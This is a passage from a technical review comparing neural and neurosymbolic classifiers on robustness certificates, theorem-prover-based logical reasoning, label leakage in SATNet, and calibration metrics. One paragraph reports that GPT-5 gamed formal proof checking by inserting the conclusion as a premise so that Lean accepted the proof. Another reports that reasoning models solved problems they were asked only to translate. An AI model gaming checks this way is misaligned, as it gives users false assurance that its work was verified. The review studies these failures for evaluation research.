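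Exact bounds for the rules can be computed, but they can take a lot of computation. The network produces an interval for each digit probability, and a sum's probability reaches its lowest and highest values when every digit probability is at one end of its interval. Two images have 20 digit probabilities and about a million combinations of endpoints, while five images have 50 and about 10¹⁵. Manginas and colleagues proved that a decision version of this calculation is NP^PP-complete, so a fast exact method for all cases is very unlikely.

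### Certified digit sums

For the digit test, Manginas and colleagues trained a network on labelled single digits to 98% accuracy and combined it with the rules of addition. The table gives the share of groups they certified at a budget of 0.001. The last column gives the share expected if every image had the same independent chance of blocking the proof. This is the two-digit result raised to the power n/2, where n is the number of digits.

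| Digits | Intervals throughout | Exact bounds for the rules | Expected from compounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90.60% | 90.60% | 90.6% |
| 3 | 86.11% | 86.17% | 86.2% |
| 4 | 81.21% | 81.33% | 82.1% |
| 5 | 76.67% | 78.31% | 78.1% |

Almost all of the decline comes from per-image failures compounding, as in the attack results. Some of these failures are ordinary misreadings, since the network gets about 2% of digits wrong even without an attack. Using intervals for the rules loses only 1.6 points, even with five digits.

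The time saved is large. At a budget of 0.01, the method with exact bounds for the rules did not finish a single group of five digits within 72 hours. Marabou, an exact verifier for neural networks, took 314 seconds per image to check the digit network alone.

However, the certified changes are very small. A budget of 0.001 is about a quarter of one grey level in an ordinary image file, and a thirtieth of the budget that Richards and colleagues gave their attacker. According to *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (2026), guarantees for neural networks often rely on simplified assumptions or heavy computation, and scaling them remains an open problem.

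### Certified driving rules

The limits are clearer on dashcam images, which have 230,400 input values compared with 784 for a handwritten digit. Manginas and colleagues used one network to detect a red light or a car in front and another to choose between braking and accelerating. The rules require the car to brake if there is a red light or a car in front, and to take exactly one of the two actions. An image counts as certified if the probability that the rules hold stays above 0.5 for every change within the budget.

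| Budget | Certified images |
|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 96.82% |
| 0.00005 | 92.68% |
| 0.0001 | 82.64% |
| 0.0005 | 6.21% |
| 0.001 | 0.00% |

The 0% does not mean that an attacker could break the rules on every image. The networks are large and the set of rules is small, so most of the looseness in the bounds comes from the intervals inside the networks. The true share of robust images lies between the certified share and the share that survives the best known attack. Manginas and colleagues ran no attacks, so at a budget of 0.001 the true share could be almost anything. They expect that training networks specifically for verification would allow proofs for larger budgets.

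The certificate also does not guarantee safe driving. It proves only that the two networks stay consistent with each other, and both could be wrong about the road. For example, if the first network misses a red light and the second chooses to accelerate, their outputs still obey the rules.

The study has no purely neural comparison for either task, so it can't show whether a written program makes a classifier easier to certify than a learned head on the same backbone would.

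### Attacks and certificates for concept models and ordinary networks

*Interpretable but Fragile?* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compares robustness certificates for a standard classifier and a concept model, both built on the same pretrained ResNet-50 backbone. The concept model predicts named attributes and then the class, using a learned second stage rather than written rules.

Zhang and colleagues changed images through an image generator instead of pixel by pixel. A small shift in the generator's internal code alters the picture gradually, while switching one of its named concepts changes a feature such as a bird's colouring. On generated bird pictures, the concept model resisted attacks on the internal code better than the standard classifier did, but it was weaker against attacks on the concepts. Zhang and colleagues use this result to explain why earlier studies disagreed. Sanchit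 Sinha and colleagues found in 2023 that the concepts were fragile, whereas Rasheed and colleagues found in 2024 that concept models were more robust when the attack targeted the final class.

For switched concepts, the tests count any change from the label on which both classifiers originally agreed. Some of the new labels may be correct, because altering a bird's colouring may make the picture show another species.

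For their certificates, Zhang and colleagues used randomised smoothing, which adds random noise many times and takes the most common answer. If the noise has standard deviation σ, the top class wins with probability p_A and the runner-up has probability p_B, the answer cannot change within a radius of

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.1, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius is 0.13. It applies to the generator's internal code, so it is no guarantee against changes to individual pixels. The guarantee also belongs to the majority vote over noisy copies, not to a single run of the classifier.

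On the bird pictures, the standard classifier generally had larger certified radii and higher accuracy with this noise. On RIVAL-10, which has 18 attributes and the same ten classes as CIFAR-10, both classifiers scored 100% and had nearly identical radii. The classifiers differed there only when Zhang and colleagues made the task harder. They found that how similar the classes were affected the comparison most, which fits the idea that the distance between classes matters.

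Using more concepts did not reliably help. With 27 concepts and the largest number of switches, the concept model changed its answer in 9.29% of cases and the standard classifier in 9.42%. With 36 concepts, the concept model changed its answer more often than the standard classifier, in 3.11% of cases compared with 2.65%.

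## Language models with and without a theorem prover

The classifiers in the earlier experiments learned their tasks from labelled data. A large language model is pretrained on huge amounts of text and usually needs only a few worked examples in its prompt to take on a new task. The purely neural and neurosymbolic classifiers can therefore use the same pretrained model, either to answer the problem directly or to translate it into formal logic for a theorem prover, a program that searches for proofs, to solve. Neither classifier is trained on the task, so the condition of equal training no longer applies, and both depend on what the model learned in pretraining.

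A typical problem gives premises and a conclusion in English. The task is to classify the conclusion as True if it follows from the premises, False if its negation follows, and Uncertain if neither does.

However, the symbolic part is less reliable here than in digit addition, where a person wrote the rule and the network could only misread the digits. The prover stays the same across problems, but the language model has to translate the premises, which serve as the rules, into logic for each new problem, and it can make mistakes in them.

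### One problem, two translations

In *LINC* (Olausson, Gu and colleagues, 2023), a language model translates each premise and the conclusion into first-order logic, which can express statements such as "for every x, if x is a dog, then x is a mammal". A prover called Prover9 then looks for a proof. LINC does this for ten translations and takes the most common label.

Bansal, Kurniawan and Frermann (2025), in *Robustness of Neurosymbolic Reasoners on First-Order Logic Problems*, give an example about a wild turkey called Tom. There are six kinds of wild turkey, and Tom is none of the first five. The conclusion is that he belongs to the sixth kind, the ocellated turkey. With the names shortened, a correct translation is:

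- ∀x (WildTurkey(x) → Eastern(x) ∨ Osceola(x) ∨ Goulds(x) ∨ Merriams(x) ∨ RioGrande(x) ∨ Ocellated(x))
- WildTurkey(Tom)
- ¬Eastern(Tom), ¬Osceola(Tom), ¬Goulds(Tom), ¬Merriams(Tom), ¬RioGrande(Tom)
- Conclusion: Ocellated(Tom)

The proof substitutes Tom for x in the first formula. Tom is a wild turkey, so at least one of the six options must hold. The negated statements rule out five of them, so Ocellated(Tom) must hold and the label is True.

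In another attempt, the model wrote the last step as WildTurkeyType(Tom, Ocellated), treating the kind of turkey as an object. Its first formula used only WildTurkey, so nothing connected being a wild turkey with having one of the six types. Prover9 could therefore prove neither the conclusion nor its negation, and the label was Uncertain. Each formula was legal, so there was no error message.

Many failures occur because the translation omits a fact the prover needs. If a model writes "Dog" in one premise and "CuteDog" in another, the prover cannot infer that a cute dog is a dog. Olausson and colleagues describe a problem in which people gain knowledge from reading books and Harry reads the book "Walden". The translation did not state that Harry is a person, or even that "Walden" is a book, so the prover could not conclude that Harry gains knowledge.

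Other translations break the rules of the logic, for example by using "Likes" with two names in one formula and one name in another. This kind of mistake affected 13% of GPT-4's translations in 2023. Bansal and colleagues sent Prover9's error messages back to the model for correction. More translations then ran, but accuracy fell because more of them had the wrong meaning.

Translation tends to lose information rather than invent it, so most translation mistakes lead LINC to answer Uncertain. Olausson and colleagues compared LINC with chain of thought, in which the model reasons step by step in English before answering. They used GPT-4 on FOLIO, a set of problems written by experts. When LINC answered True or False, it was right 93% of the time, compared with 81% for chain of thought. But it identified only 60% of the true and false conclusions, while chain of thought identified 75%. Overall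 accuracy was similar, at 72.5% for LINC and 75.3% for chain of thought. A user who can send uncertain cases to a person might well prefer a system that errs by answering Uncertain, as LINC usually does.

Translation is much easier on ProofWriter, a set of computer-generated problems with short, regular sentences. LINC reached 98.3% on this set with GPT-4, 26 points more than chain of thought.

### Changing the nouns

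A prover's results should not depend on what the words mean. In 2024, Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues created a way to test this by replacing key nouns in 81 FOLIO problems with implausible ones while keeping the logic and the labels the same. For instance, "all trout are fish" might become "all trout are furniture". The changed problems are called counterfactual versions.

Bansal and colleagues tested five open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on both versions. They compared LINC with three purely neural methods: answering directly, chain of thought, and a scratchpad method in which the model writes logical formulas but draws the conclusion itself. For every method, the final answer was the majority answer from ten attempts. The table shows percentage accuracy on the original problems, then on the counterfactual ones.

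| Model | Direct | Scratchpad | Chain of thought | LINC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 0.3 7B | 85.2 → 44.4 | 87.7 → 65.4 | 87.7 → 61.7 | 60.5 → 56.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 84.0 → 65.4 | 86.4 → 76.5 | 87.7 → 86.4 | 66.7 → 66.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.4 → 48.1 | 87.7 → 72.8 | 92.6 → 72.8 | 60.5 → 55.6 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90.1 → 72.8 | 87.7 → 75.3 | 92.6 → 90.1 | 69.1 → 66.7 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 92.6 → 81.5 | 91.4 → 86.4 | 88.9 → 90.1 | 70.4 → 74.1 |

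LINC's accuracy changes by less than 5 points with every model. The neural methods lose more than 10 points in ten of their 15 tests. (A few differences printed in the paper don't match its accuracies. For Llama's direct answers, it gives a drop of 29.6 points where the accuracies imply 38.3.)

Yet chain of thought is more accurate than LINC with all five models, even on the counterfactual problems, where it leads by 5 to 23 points. LINC beats direct answers on those problems with three models but never beats the scratchpad. As with attack success rates, a small drop in accuracy can mean only that the classifier was less accurate to begin with.

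The sample is also small. Each problem is worth 1.2 points, so a drop of 5 points is four problems, and LINC may be affected even though the change wasn't statistically significant. Still, the contrast with direct answers is too large and consistent to be chance. With Qwen2.5 7B, about a fifth of the direct answers moved from True to False, as one would expect if the model relied on world knowledge instead of the premises. Chain of thought prevented most of this shift in three of the five models.

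On the full FOLIO validation set of 204 problems, chain of thought scored 56% to 77% and LINC 53% to 68%. Asking the model to explain each translation before writing it raised LINC's accuracy by 1 to 10 points, but LINC still scored lower than chain of thought. Chain of thought has improved more than LINC since the original 2023 study. In that study, LINC scored 56% on FOLIO with StarCoder+, a 15-billion-parameter model, and 63% with GPT-3.5, while chain of thought scored 42% and 55%.

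### Trained networks and prompted models

A pretrained model can also replace the trained network in a system like Scallop, with the written program left unchanged. Stein, Velingker and colleagues (2025) tested this on five benchmarks in *The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models*. Their foundation model, a large pretrained model that suits many tasks, had to name the symbols in each input, such as a digit or the shape of a leaf, and a program computed the answer from them. The comparison is therefore between two neurosymbolic systems, only one of which uses a network trained on the task.

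The table gives accuracy in per cent for Scallop, three sizes of Qwen2.5-VL, and the best prompted model on each benchmark.

| Task | Scallop | 3B | 7B | 72B | Best prompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of five digits | 97.5 | 7.5 | 59.5 | 79.0 | 86.0 (GPT-4o) |
| Handwritten formulas | 96.6 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 25.0 | 71.0 (Gemini 2.0 Flash) |
| Family relations (CLUTRR) | 40.0 | 56.0 | 64.0 | 79.0 | 79.0 (Qwen 72B) |
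| Questions about objects (CLEVR) | 75.0 | 25.0 | 65.0 | 90.0 | 90.0 (Qwen 72B) |
| Leaves | 81.1 | 21.5 | 33.5 | 39.0 | 50.9 (GPT-4o) |

Larger models generally narrow the gap with Scallop, and on two tasks they beat it by a wide margin. The remaining gap on digit sums comes from small differences in how accurately each digit is read. If errors are independent, 86% accuracy on five digits implies about 97% on each digit, while Scallop's 97.5% implies 99.5%.

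The leaf result is harder to interpret because Scallop may be getting the right species from the wrong attributes. Stein and colleagues took leaves that Scallop classified correctly and a prompted Gemini model misclassified, and asked ten people whether Scallop's attributes were right. Scallop's attributes were wrong in 59% of the judgements about the leaf's edge and 60% of those about its shape. People hardly agreed with each other about texture. Training on species labels seems to have taught the network to output whichever attributes the program needed, as with the antlers in the CIFAR-10 table. A prompted model isn't trained to fit the program, so it describes the leaf as it appears and loses accuracy when the program expects something else.

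Adding 3% random noise to the images lowered accuracy on handwritten formulas by 21 points for the trained system and 6 for the prompted one. On leaves, the losses were 11 and 6 points, but they were about equal as a share of each system's accuracy without noise.

Another test compared Gemini 2.0 Flash with and without a program on CLUTRR puzzles, which describe a family in a short text and ask how two of its members are related. Longer puzzles need more steps, such as working out that a mother's brother is an uncle and that the uncle's daughter is a cousin. When a program combined the relations, the model's accuracy stayed high as the number of steps grew, while its accuracy with chain of thought was lower. The program had the advantage of rules that people had written in advance, whereas in LINC the model has to produce the rules itself.

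### Does a prover still help reasoning models?

Provers help newer models less because these models reason at length before they answer. Ganguly, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Grammars of Formal Uncertainty*, compared models' direct answers with those obtained by translating the problems for Z3, a solver for logical constraints. On FOLIO, OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini got 94.5% right directly and 50.0% through the solver. On ProofWriter, the solver raised o3-mini's accuracy from 88.9% to 94.2% but lowered that of DeepSeek R1, another reasoning model, from 94.2% to 49.4%. Amonkar, Kayan and colleagues (2025), in *A Reality Check of Language Models as Formalizers on Constraint Satisfaction Problems*, found that translating constraint problems did worse than solving them directly in 15 of 24 combinations of model and dataset.

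The best recent evidence comes from *Prove What You Can* (Canoğlu and Qara, 2026). They tested five models: DeepSeek V4 Flash, GPT-5 Nano, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Grok 4.3 and Qwen 3.5 Flash. Each model kept the same reasoning settings for every method. The table gives mean accuracy in per cent. ProverQA contains problems that need six to nine steps.

| Method | FOLIO | ProofWriter | ProverQA |
|---|---|---|---|
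| Direct answer | 80.0 | 83.2 | 65.4 |
| Chain of thought | 80.9 | 87.0 | 65.0 |
| LINC | 78.0 | 96.4 | 64.8 |
| Whole-problem translation | 77.5 | 97.2 | 71.5 |
| Hybrid | 88.4 | 96.8 | 78.8 |

Handing the whole problem to a prover still helps a lot on ProofWriter but not on FOLIO. On PrOntoQA, an easier benchmark, nearly every method scored close to 100%.

Canoğlu and Qara's hybrid method uses the prover more selectively. The language model writes a proof in small steps, lists the premises each step uses, and gives a verdict. The prover checks each step. A verdict of True or False stands, but if the verdict is Uncertain, the prover tries to prove the conclusion or its negation from the premises and the steps that passed. This works because when the models were wrong, they had usually stopped reasoning too soon and rarely chose the opposite label. Across all the tests, the prover corrected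 326 answers and made 19 correct answers wrong. Most of its wrong changes came from self-contradictory translations, from which any conclusion can be proved.

A prover can still help current reasoning models, by 7.5 points over chain of thought on FOLIO and 13.7 on ProverQA. Some of that gain may come from the extra attempt at uncertain cases. The comparison can't rule this out, because no method gives the language model a second attempt without the prover. The gain over chain of thought on FOLIO also varies by model, from 12 points for Gemini to 3 for Grok, which was already at 85%. Four of the five models are light, cheap versions and Grok ran at low reasoning effort, so the strongest models might gain less.

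A valid proof also doesn't guarantee that the formulas match the original problem. Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026), in *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, had GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 write both the translation and the proof for Lean 4, a program that checks proofs. On FOLIO, about 94% of the True and False answers were right. When the researchers fixed the translation before the proof stage, GPT-5 sometimes added premises while writing the proof. In 59 of 105 such cases, the added premise was the conclusion itself. Lean accepts such a proof because it checks only whether the conclusion follows from the formulas.

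Reasoning models also complicate the comparison because they can start solving a problem they were asked only to translate. In *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers*, Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues (2026) asked three reasoning models to translate constraint problems and leave the solving to a program. In 85% of cases, the model started solving the problem itself before it wrote the program. Most programs still computed the answer independently, but 9% reused some or all of the model's own solution. Replacing the values in the problem with placeholders, and supplying them only when the program ran, removed 97% of this behaviour without reducing accuracy.

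### Little evidence on calibration

A prover returns a label without a probability, so confidence must be estimated another way, such as from the share of translations that lead to the same label. No published work appears to compare the ECE of a model's direct answers with the ECE of its answers through a prover.

Ganguly and colleagues come closest to comparing the calibration of the two kinds of classifier. They measured how well various signals predict whether a solver-based answer is correct. For o3-mini on ProofWriter, the ECE was 0.04 for agreement among direct answers and 0.85 for agreement among solver answers. Nearly all the solver's answers were right, so their confidence scores under the second signal must have been very low. On StrategyQA, which tests general knowledge, the ECEs were 0.16 and 0.15, respectively. These results can't show which kind of classifier is better calibrated,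 because both signals were used to predict the correctness of the same solver-based answers.

In Canoğlu and Qara's hybrid method, the share of proof steps that the prover could confirm is a rougher guide to whether the model's own verdict is right. On ProofWriter, the verdict was right 91% of the time when the prover confirmed every step and 66% when it confirmed only some. On ProverQA, the figures were 65% and 57%, so about a third of the verdicts were wrong even when the prover confirmed every step.

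## How to compare the two fairly

Richards and colleagues gave both kinds of classifier the same images, labels and backbone. A large difference remains because only the neurosymbolic classifier receives the rules, which can give it much more information than the purely neural classifier gets from the same data. For sums of five digits, the rule of addition gives the label of all 100,000 digit combinations, while a training set of 12,000 groups contains at most 12,000 of them.

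The program also encodes simpler facts: each image shows one of ten symbols, the order of the images doesn't matter, and a particular network output stands for a particular digit. If the neurosymbolic classifier wins, its advantage may come from the arithmetic or from one of these facts. A designer could build some of them into a neural network without writing a rule for addition.

### Is the system better, or are the rules?

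*How to Think About Benchmarking Neurosymbolic AI?* (Ott, Ledaguenel and colleagues, 2023) separates two questions that a benchmark can answer: how well a whole system performs, and whether combining neural and symbolic parts is what helps.

For someone choosing a system to use, a comparison can be fair even if one system is given knowledge that the other lacks. Anyone can write down the rule of addition, and a method that uses it well deserves credit. The neural system should then also have its best available design, and the comparison should include the cost of writing rules, labelling data and running the computers. Marra and colleagues recommend evaluating financial cost, environmental impact and training needs alongside accuracy.

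To find out whether the symbolic layer causes a gain, an experimenter has to change that layer and hold as much else as possible constant. Ott and colleagues suggest reporting the number of trainable weights, the number of settings chosen before training, and the number of arithmetic operations. These figures show whether one classifier is simply larger, but they don't equalise knowledge. That takes control conditions:

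| Control | What changes | What a remaining neurosymbolic advantage would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Structured head | The neural network reads each image separately and ignores their order | The arithmetic itself helps |
| Concept labels | Both classifiers get the same few labelled digits | The program does more than name the digits |
| Rule-based loss | The neural network learns with a penalty for breaking the rules but runs without them | Applying the rules in use helps |
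| Shuffled rules | A second neurosymbolic classifier gets a program of the same form with wrong content | If the correct program beats this one, the content of the rules matters |

The structured head is probably the most important control for digit sums. Five digits form only 2,002 unordered collections, so a network that ignores order has far fewer cases to learn. Each collection would appear about six times on average in 12,000 training groups. The purely neural classifiers of Richards and colleagues did well whenever each combination appeared at least five times in training, so a network with this structure might well learn the task that theirs could not.

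Shuffled rules need some care, because a network can sometimes undo the change. Suppose the wrong program subtracts the sum of the five digits from 45. The network can read every digit d as 9 − d, and the program's answer is then

45 − Σ(9 − d_i) = Σ d_i

which is the correct sum, although every digit is wrong. A better control takes the table of all 100,000 combinations and reassigns the sums at random, keeping the number of combinations for each sum the same. No renaming of the digits is likely to repair that.

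The same control for a table of attributes could shuffle the rows of the CIFAR-10 table so that "feathers, wings, animal" described trucks. The training labels name only the class, so the network could learn to predict "feathers" for trucks. If accuracy hardly changed, the original table would be helping only as a set of codes, and its facts about animals and vehicles would be adding little to accuracy. Richards and colleagues did not run this test.

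Smaller errors in the rules are also worth testing, since real rules contain them. Marra and colleagues warn that incorrect or overly strict constraints can lower performance. An experimenter could corrupt 1%, 5% and 20% of the rows in a program's table and plot how quickly accuracy falls.

### Same rule, different systems

A result obtained with one neurosymbolic system may not hold for another. In *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, Takemura and Inoue (2026) trained digit classifiers without labels for the digit 6. They instead supplied the rule that an image is a 6 if it looks like a 9 when turned upside down.

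Of the seven systems given this rule, four recognised none of the sixes in the MNIST test set, one recognised 7.8%, and the other two recognised 92.3% and 97.7%. The systems that failed satisfied the rule trivially by not classifying an upside-down 6 as a 9, so the rule never applied.

This also limits semantic consistency, a measure that Ott and colleagues recommend, which is the share of predictions that agree with the background knowledge. It is informative only alongside accuracy. The network trained with semantic loss never answered 9 for an upside-down 6, so all its predictions on those images were consistent with the rule, but all of them were wrong.

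Even the arithmetic used to combine truth values affects the outcome. Takemura and Inoue compared several ways of computing "and" from truth values between 0 and 1, using a task that involved adding two digits. Taking the smaller value gave 82.9% digit accuracy, and multiplying the values gave 91.7%. A study that tests one such method can support a conclusion about that method, but it is much weaker evidence about rules in general.

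### Baselines that can do the task

The purely neural classifier in a comparison is often weaker than it needs to be. For example, when Richards and colleagues used a stronger neural network to classify leaves, the ranking on clean images reversed.

By contrast, *Neural-Symbolic Integration with Evolvable Policies* used a strong baseline, an ordinary network with a median accuracy above 98%. Neither classifier received the rules. The neurosymbolic system started with an empty program and built one by adding candidate rules to copies of a classifier, training the copies and selecting a fit one to continue. It reached about the same accuracy, but it had to train a population of networks in each of up to 500 generations.

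So a neurosymbolic system doesn't necessarily have an advantage on a rule-based task, especially when it has to find the rules itself. The neural network had an easy version of the problem, though, with plenty of examples of each combination. The neurosymbolic system produced rules that a person can read, and the paper calls the extra computing this took the price of interpretability.

Takemura and Inoue report a very different result for neural heads. On sums of two digits, four kinds of learned head had digit accuracies between 8.6% and 13.2%, while their rule-based method reached 95.4%. They conclude that learning effectively from such weak labels requires outside knowledge.

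The neural networks could have scored this low even if they had separated the ten digits perfectly. Each network had ten outputs per image followed by a learned head, and its training labels were sums. As the paper describes the heads, nothing in them determined which output should stand for which digit. If an output that responds to 3s is swapped with one that responds to 7s, the head can swap its weights to match, and the predicted sums stay the same. The outputs could therefore end up in an arbitrary order. With a random order, one output in ten matches its digit on average, so the expected digit accuracy is 10%, close to what all four heads scored.

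Measuring sum accuracy and matched digit accuracy would show what the networks had learned. The comparison leaves out the accuracy of the predicted sums, which could have been high because there were 10,000 training pairs and only 100 digit combinations. Matched digit accuracy is the digit accuracy after a small labelled set is used to find the best-scoring match between outputs and digits.

A neurosymbolic classifier needs both the matched score and the ordinary one. Its program assigns a meaning to each output, so an output with the wrong name is a fault, as the concept checks for reasoning shortcuts showed. If the matched score is high but the ordinary score is low, the network can tell the digits apart but gives them the wrong names.

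### Leaked labels in visual Sudoku

Information can also reach a classifier by accident, as happened with SATNet. Po-Wei Wang and colleagues introduced SATNet in 2019 as a layer that learns logical rules from examples and can be added on top of a neural network. Its best-known result was on visual Sudoku, where the network received pictures of a puzzle's given digits, about 36 per puzzle, and had to fill in the rest of the 81 cells. Wang and colleagues reported that it completed 63.2% of test puzzles without being told the rules of Sudoku.

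In work first presented in 2020, Chang, Flokas and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing SATNet's Ability to Solve the Symbol Grounding Problem*, found that the training procedure had been giving away the identity of the pictured digits. The training loss compared the system's output with the solved puzzle in every cell:

loss = loss on given cells + loss on empty cells

SATNet copies the given cells from its input to its output. When the cells are symbols, the copy is always right and the first term is zero. When they are pictures, the copy is the network's prediction of each digit, and the first term trains the network on the correct one. The system therefore learned from about 36 digit labels per puzzle, although the task was supposed to withhold them.

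When Chang and colleagues removed the first term, SATNet's accuracy on visual Sudoku fell to 0%. Its accuracy stayed at 97.6% on puzzles supplied as symbols, so it could learn the rules of Sudoku, but it could not learn the rules and the meaning of the pictures together.

They also found that the original result was hard to reproduce. Even with the leaked labels, eight of ten runs failed completely and the average accuracy was 11.9%. Topan, Rolnick and Si (2021), in *Techniques for Symbol Grounding with SATNet*, traced this instability to a software bug and to how error signals reached the digit network. After they corrected both, the version with leaked labels solved 66.5% of puzzles.

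Topan and colleagues then restored most of the performance without the leak. They first sorted the digit images into nine groups by appearance, without using labels. This gave the network groups of similar images but not the digit each group represented. They then found the best-fitting assignment of groups to digits by using a special loss that compared the system's answers for the empty cells with the correct ones. Once they had this assignment, they trained the whole system further, and it solved 64.8% of puzzles.

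The 64.8% figure includes an extra correction layer, which Topan and colleagues call a proofreader. With the same layer, the version with leaked labels reached 67.6%, about three points higher. The version without leaked labels was also less reliable, because it needed roughly 88% of the images sorted into the right group, and four of ten sorting attempts fell short. The small spread of the 64.8% result suggests that it describes only successful attempts. If so, and if the failed attempts solve no puzzles, a single attempt would solve about 0.6 × 64.8% = 39% of puzzles on average.

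A similar leak could affect a digit-sum experiment even if the loss doesn't use the digit labels. If an experimenter uses labelled digits to decide when to stop training or to choose the best of several runs, the classifier benefits from those labels. These decisions should use only the sums, unless the comparison openly includes digit labels and both sides get them.

### Attacks that suit each classifier

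If an attack works poorly on one design, that design will look more robust than it is. Top-k reasoning could weaken gradient-based attacks, because the gradients contain no information about discarded proofs.

In the earlier example, a network gives each of five correct digits a probability of 0.8 and the next digit up 0.2. The sum that is one too high has five equally likely proofs, one for each image that might be misread. With k=3, the program keeps only three. An attacker trying to raise the score of this wrong sum learns how to push three of the images towards a misreading. For the other two images, the gradient for the higher digit is zero, even if one of them would be the easiest to change.

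Sums offer a simple way around this. An attacker can calculate exact gradients by adding one image at a time:

P_i(s) = Σ_d P_{i−1}(s − d) · p_i(d)

Here P_i(s) is the probability that the first i digits add up to s, and p_i(d) is the probability that image i shows d. The calculation begins with P_0(0) = 1. For five images it takes 950 multiplications and covers all 100,000 combinations. The attacker can use these gradients to alter the images and then test the altered images on the actual top-k classifier.

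Other programs may have no usable gradients. Marra and colleagues describe training methods that treat a logical solver as a black box and estimate a gradient from extra calls to it. An attacker can use the same methods, so a lack of gradients does not by itself make a program safer.

An adaptive attack is one designed for the classifier it targets. Against digit addition, the attacker needs only one misread digit, so a good attack looks for the image that is closest to being misread and ignores the program. Against a learned head, it can work on the raw scores before softmax and try to raise the best wrong score above the correct one:

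margin = (highest wrong score) − (correct score)

Using raw scores also avoids a numerical problem. When a network gives one class nearly all the probability, its softmax probabilities can round to exactly 0 and 1, which leaves an ordinary attack with no gradient.

Each classifier should also be tested with an attack that uses no gradients, such as one that tries random changes and keeps those that reduce the margin of the correct answer. Such attacks are usually weaker, so if one succeeds where the gradient attack failed, the gradients were probably misleading. An input counts as safe only if every attack on it fails.

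Richards and colleagues used one budget per task, which can hide a change in ranking at other budgets. Testing several budgets gives a curve, and including a large one helps check the attack. At a budget of 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, an attacker can turn every pixel the same grey. All inputs then look alike, and no classifier can get more than about 6% of five-digit sums right. If accuracy stays far above that, the attack is flawed. The attack may also be too weak if accuracy keeps falling as it gets more steps or more random starting points. Richards and colleagues' comparison of different k values at test time can't rule out hidden gradients, because it changed the classifier and the attack together.

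A fair comparison should include both accuracy under attack and attack success rate at each attack budget, because the two can rank classifiers differently. For backdoor attacks, it should include both metrics for the attacker's best target and averaged over all targets.

### Confidence without misleading bins

ECE depends on how one divides predictions into bins. For example, a classifier might make 100 predictions with confidence 0.62, of which 72 are right, and 100 with confidence 0.68, of which 58 are right. In one bin from 0.6 to 0.7, the average confidence and the accuracy are both 0.65, so the gap is 0. Splitting that bin at 0.65 gives two bins, each with a gap of 0.10. Both choices are valid, so a study should report ECE for several numbers of bins and include some results where each bin holds the same number of predictions.

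MCE is more fragile because a nearly empty bin can determine it. If a bin holds a single prediction with confidence 0.65, its gap is 0.35 when the prediction is right and 0.65 when it is wrong, so even a perfectly calibrated classifier would have an MCE of at least 0.35. With five predictions at this confidence, chance alone produces an average gap of about 0.17, and with 500, less than 0.02. MCE would be more meaningful if each bin had to hold a minimum number of predictions, and if it were reported with the bin counts and an estimate of its uncertainty.

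A useless classifier can also have a low ECE. If it ignored the images and always assigned each possible sum of five digits a probability equal to its frequency, its confidence would be 0.06 and its accuracy about 0.06, so its ECE would be near 0.

Proper scoring rules avoid this. They are measures for which a classifier gets the best expected score by reporting the true probabilities. The Brier score is one example:

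Brier score = Σ_j (p_j − 1[j = y])²

Here p_j is the probability of label j, and the bracket is 1 for the correct label y and 0 otherwise. A perfect classifier scores 0, while the one that ignores the images scores about 0.96. To see why honesty pays, consider a yes-or-no event with true probability q. If a classifier reports p, the expected squared error for "yes" is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

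The last term doesn't depend on p, and the other is smallest when p = q. The logarithmic score, −log p_y, is also proper, but it becomes infinite if the correct label gets probability 0, which can happen when a system discards or samples proofs. The Brier score is therefore the safer main measure for this comparison.

Both scores assume probabilities that add up to 1. Top-k outputs may not, so they need rescaling first. A study should report results before and after rescaling, because a user who sees the raw outputs gets the original error.

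Both classifiers should also get the same recalibration. Temperature scaling usually divides the raw scores of a neural network by a number T before softmax. A symbolic program has no such scores, but the same operation can work directly on label probabilities:

new p_j = p_j^(1/T) / Σ_i p_i^(1/T)

For a softmax output, this gives the same result as dividing the raw scores by T. The experimenter chooses T for each classifier on the same held-out examples. The predicted label doesn't change, so accuracy stays the same. If one classifier's disadvantage disappears after this step, a developer can fix the fault with a single number. The two classifiers should also train with the same loss where possible, unlike those in the speech experiment.

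### Runs, tuning and matched accuracy

An average over runs can hide two different kinds of result. Chang and colleagues devised a simple test in which a network sorts digit images into ten unnamed symbols and a second stage learns which symbol belongs with which output. When they replaced SATNet with two ordinary layers, accuracy averaged 72.1% over ten runs, but three runs did no better than chance, so the other seven must have averaged about 98%. This accurate but unreliable network has a different problem from one that reaches 72% every time. A study should show every run and decide in advance what counts as a failure.

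The same experiments show why identical settings are not equal treatment. With SATNet's learning rate held at 0.001, changing only the backbone's learning rate moved average accuracy from 19.9% to 96.3%:

| Backbone learning rate | SATNet accuracy | Failed runs out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 19.9% | 9 |
| 0.0001 | 90.0% | 1 |
| 0.00001 | 96.3% | 0 |

Changing the backbone's optimiser and its output function raised accuracy further, to 99.1%. Chang and colleagues report only one learning rate for the network without SATNet, so the two scores don't reflect equal effort. Takemura and Inoue used one learning rate and five passes through the data for every method, which favours whichever method suits those settings. A fairer comparison would give each method the same number of attempts to find good settings, with separate learning rates for the backbone and the second stage.

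Two methods can also need very different amounts of computing for the same number of passes over the training data. In another experiment by Takemura and Inoue, with 25,600 training examples, five passes took 16 seconds for the neural baseline and roughly an hour for DeepProbLog, long enough to train the neural network more than 200 times. A study should report the total time spent on tuning and training, and ideally compare the methods at equal time as well as equal data.

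Paired tests make better use of the test set. Both classifiers answer the same questions, so the informative cases are those where only one of them is right. If b counts the cases that only the first gets right and c those that only the second gets right, then

z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

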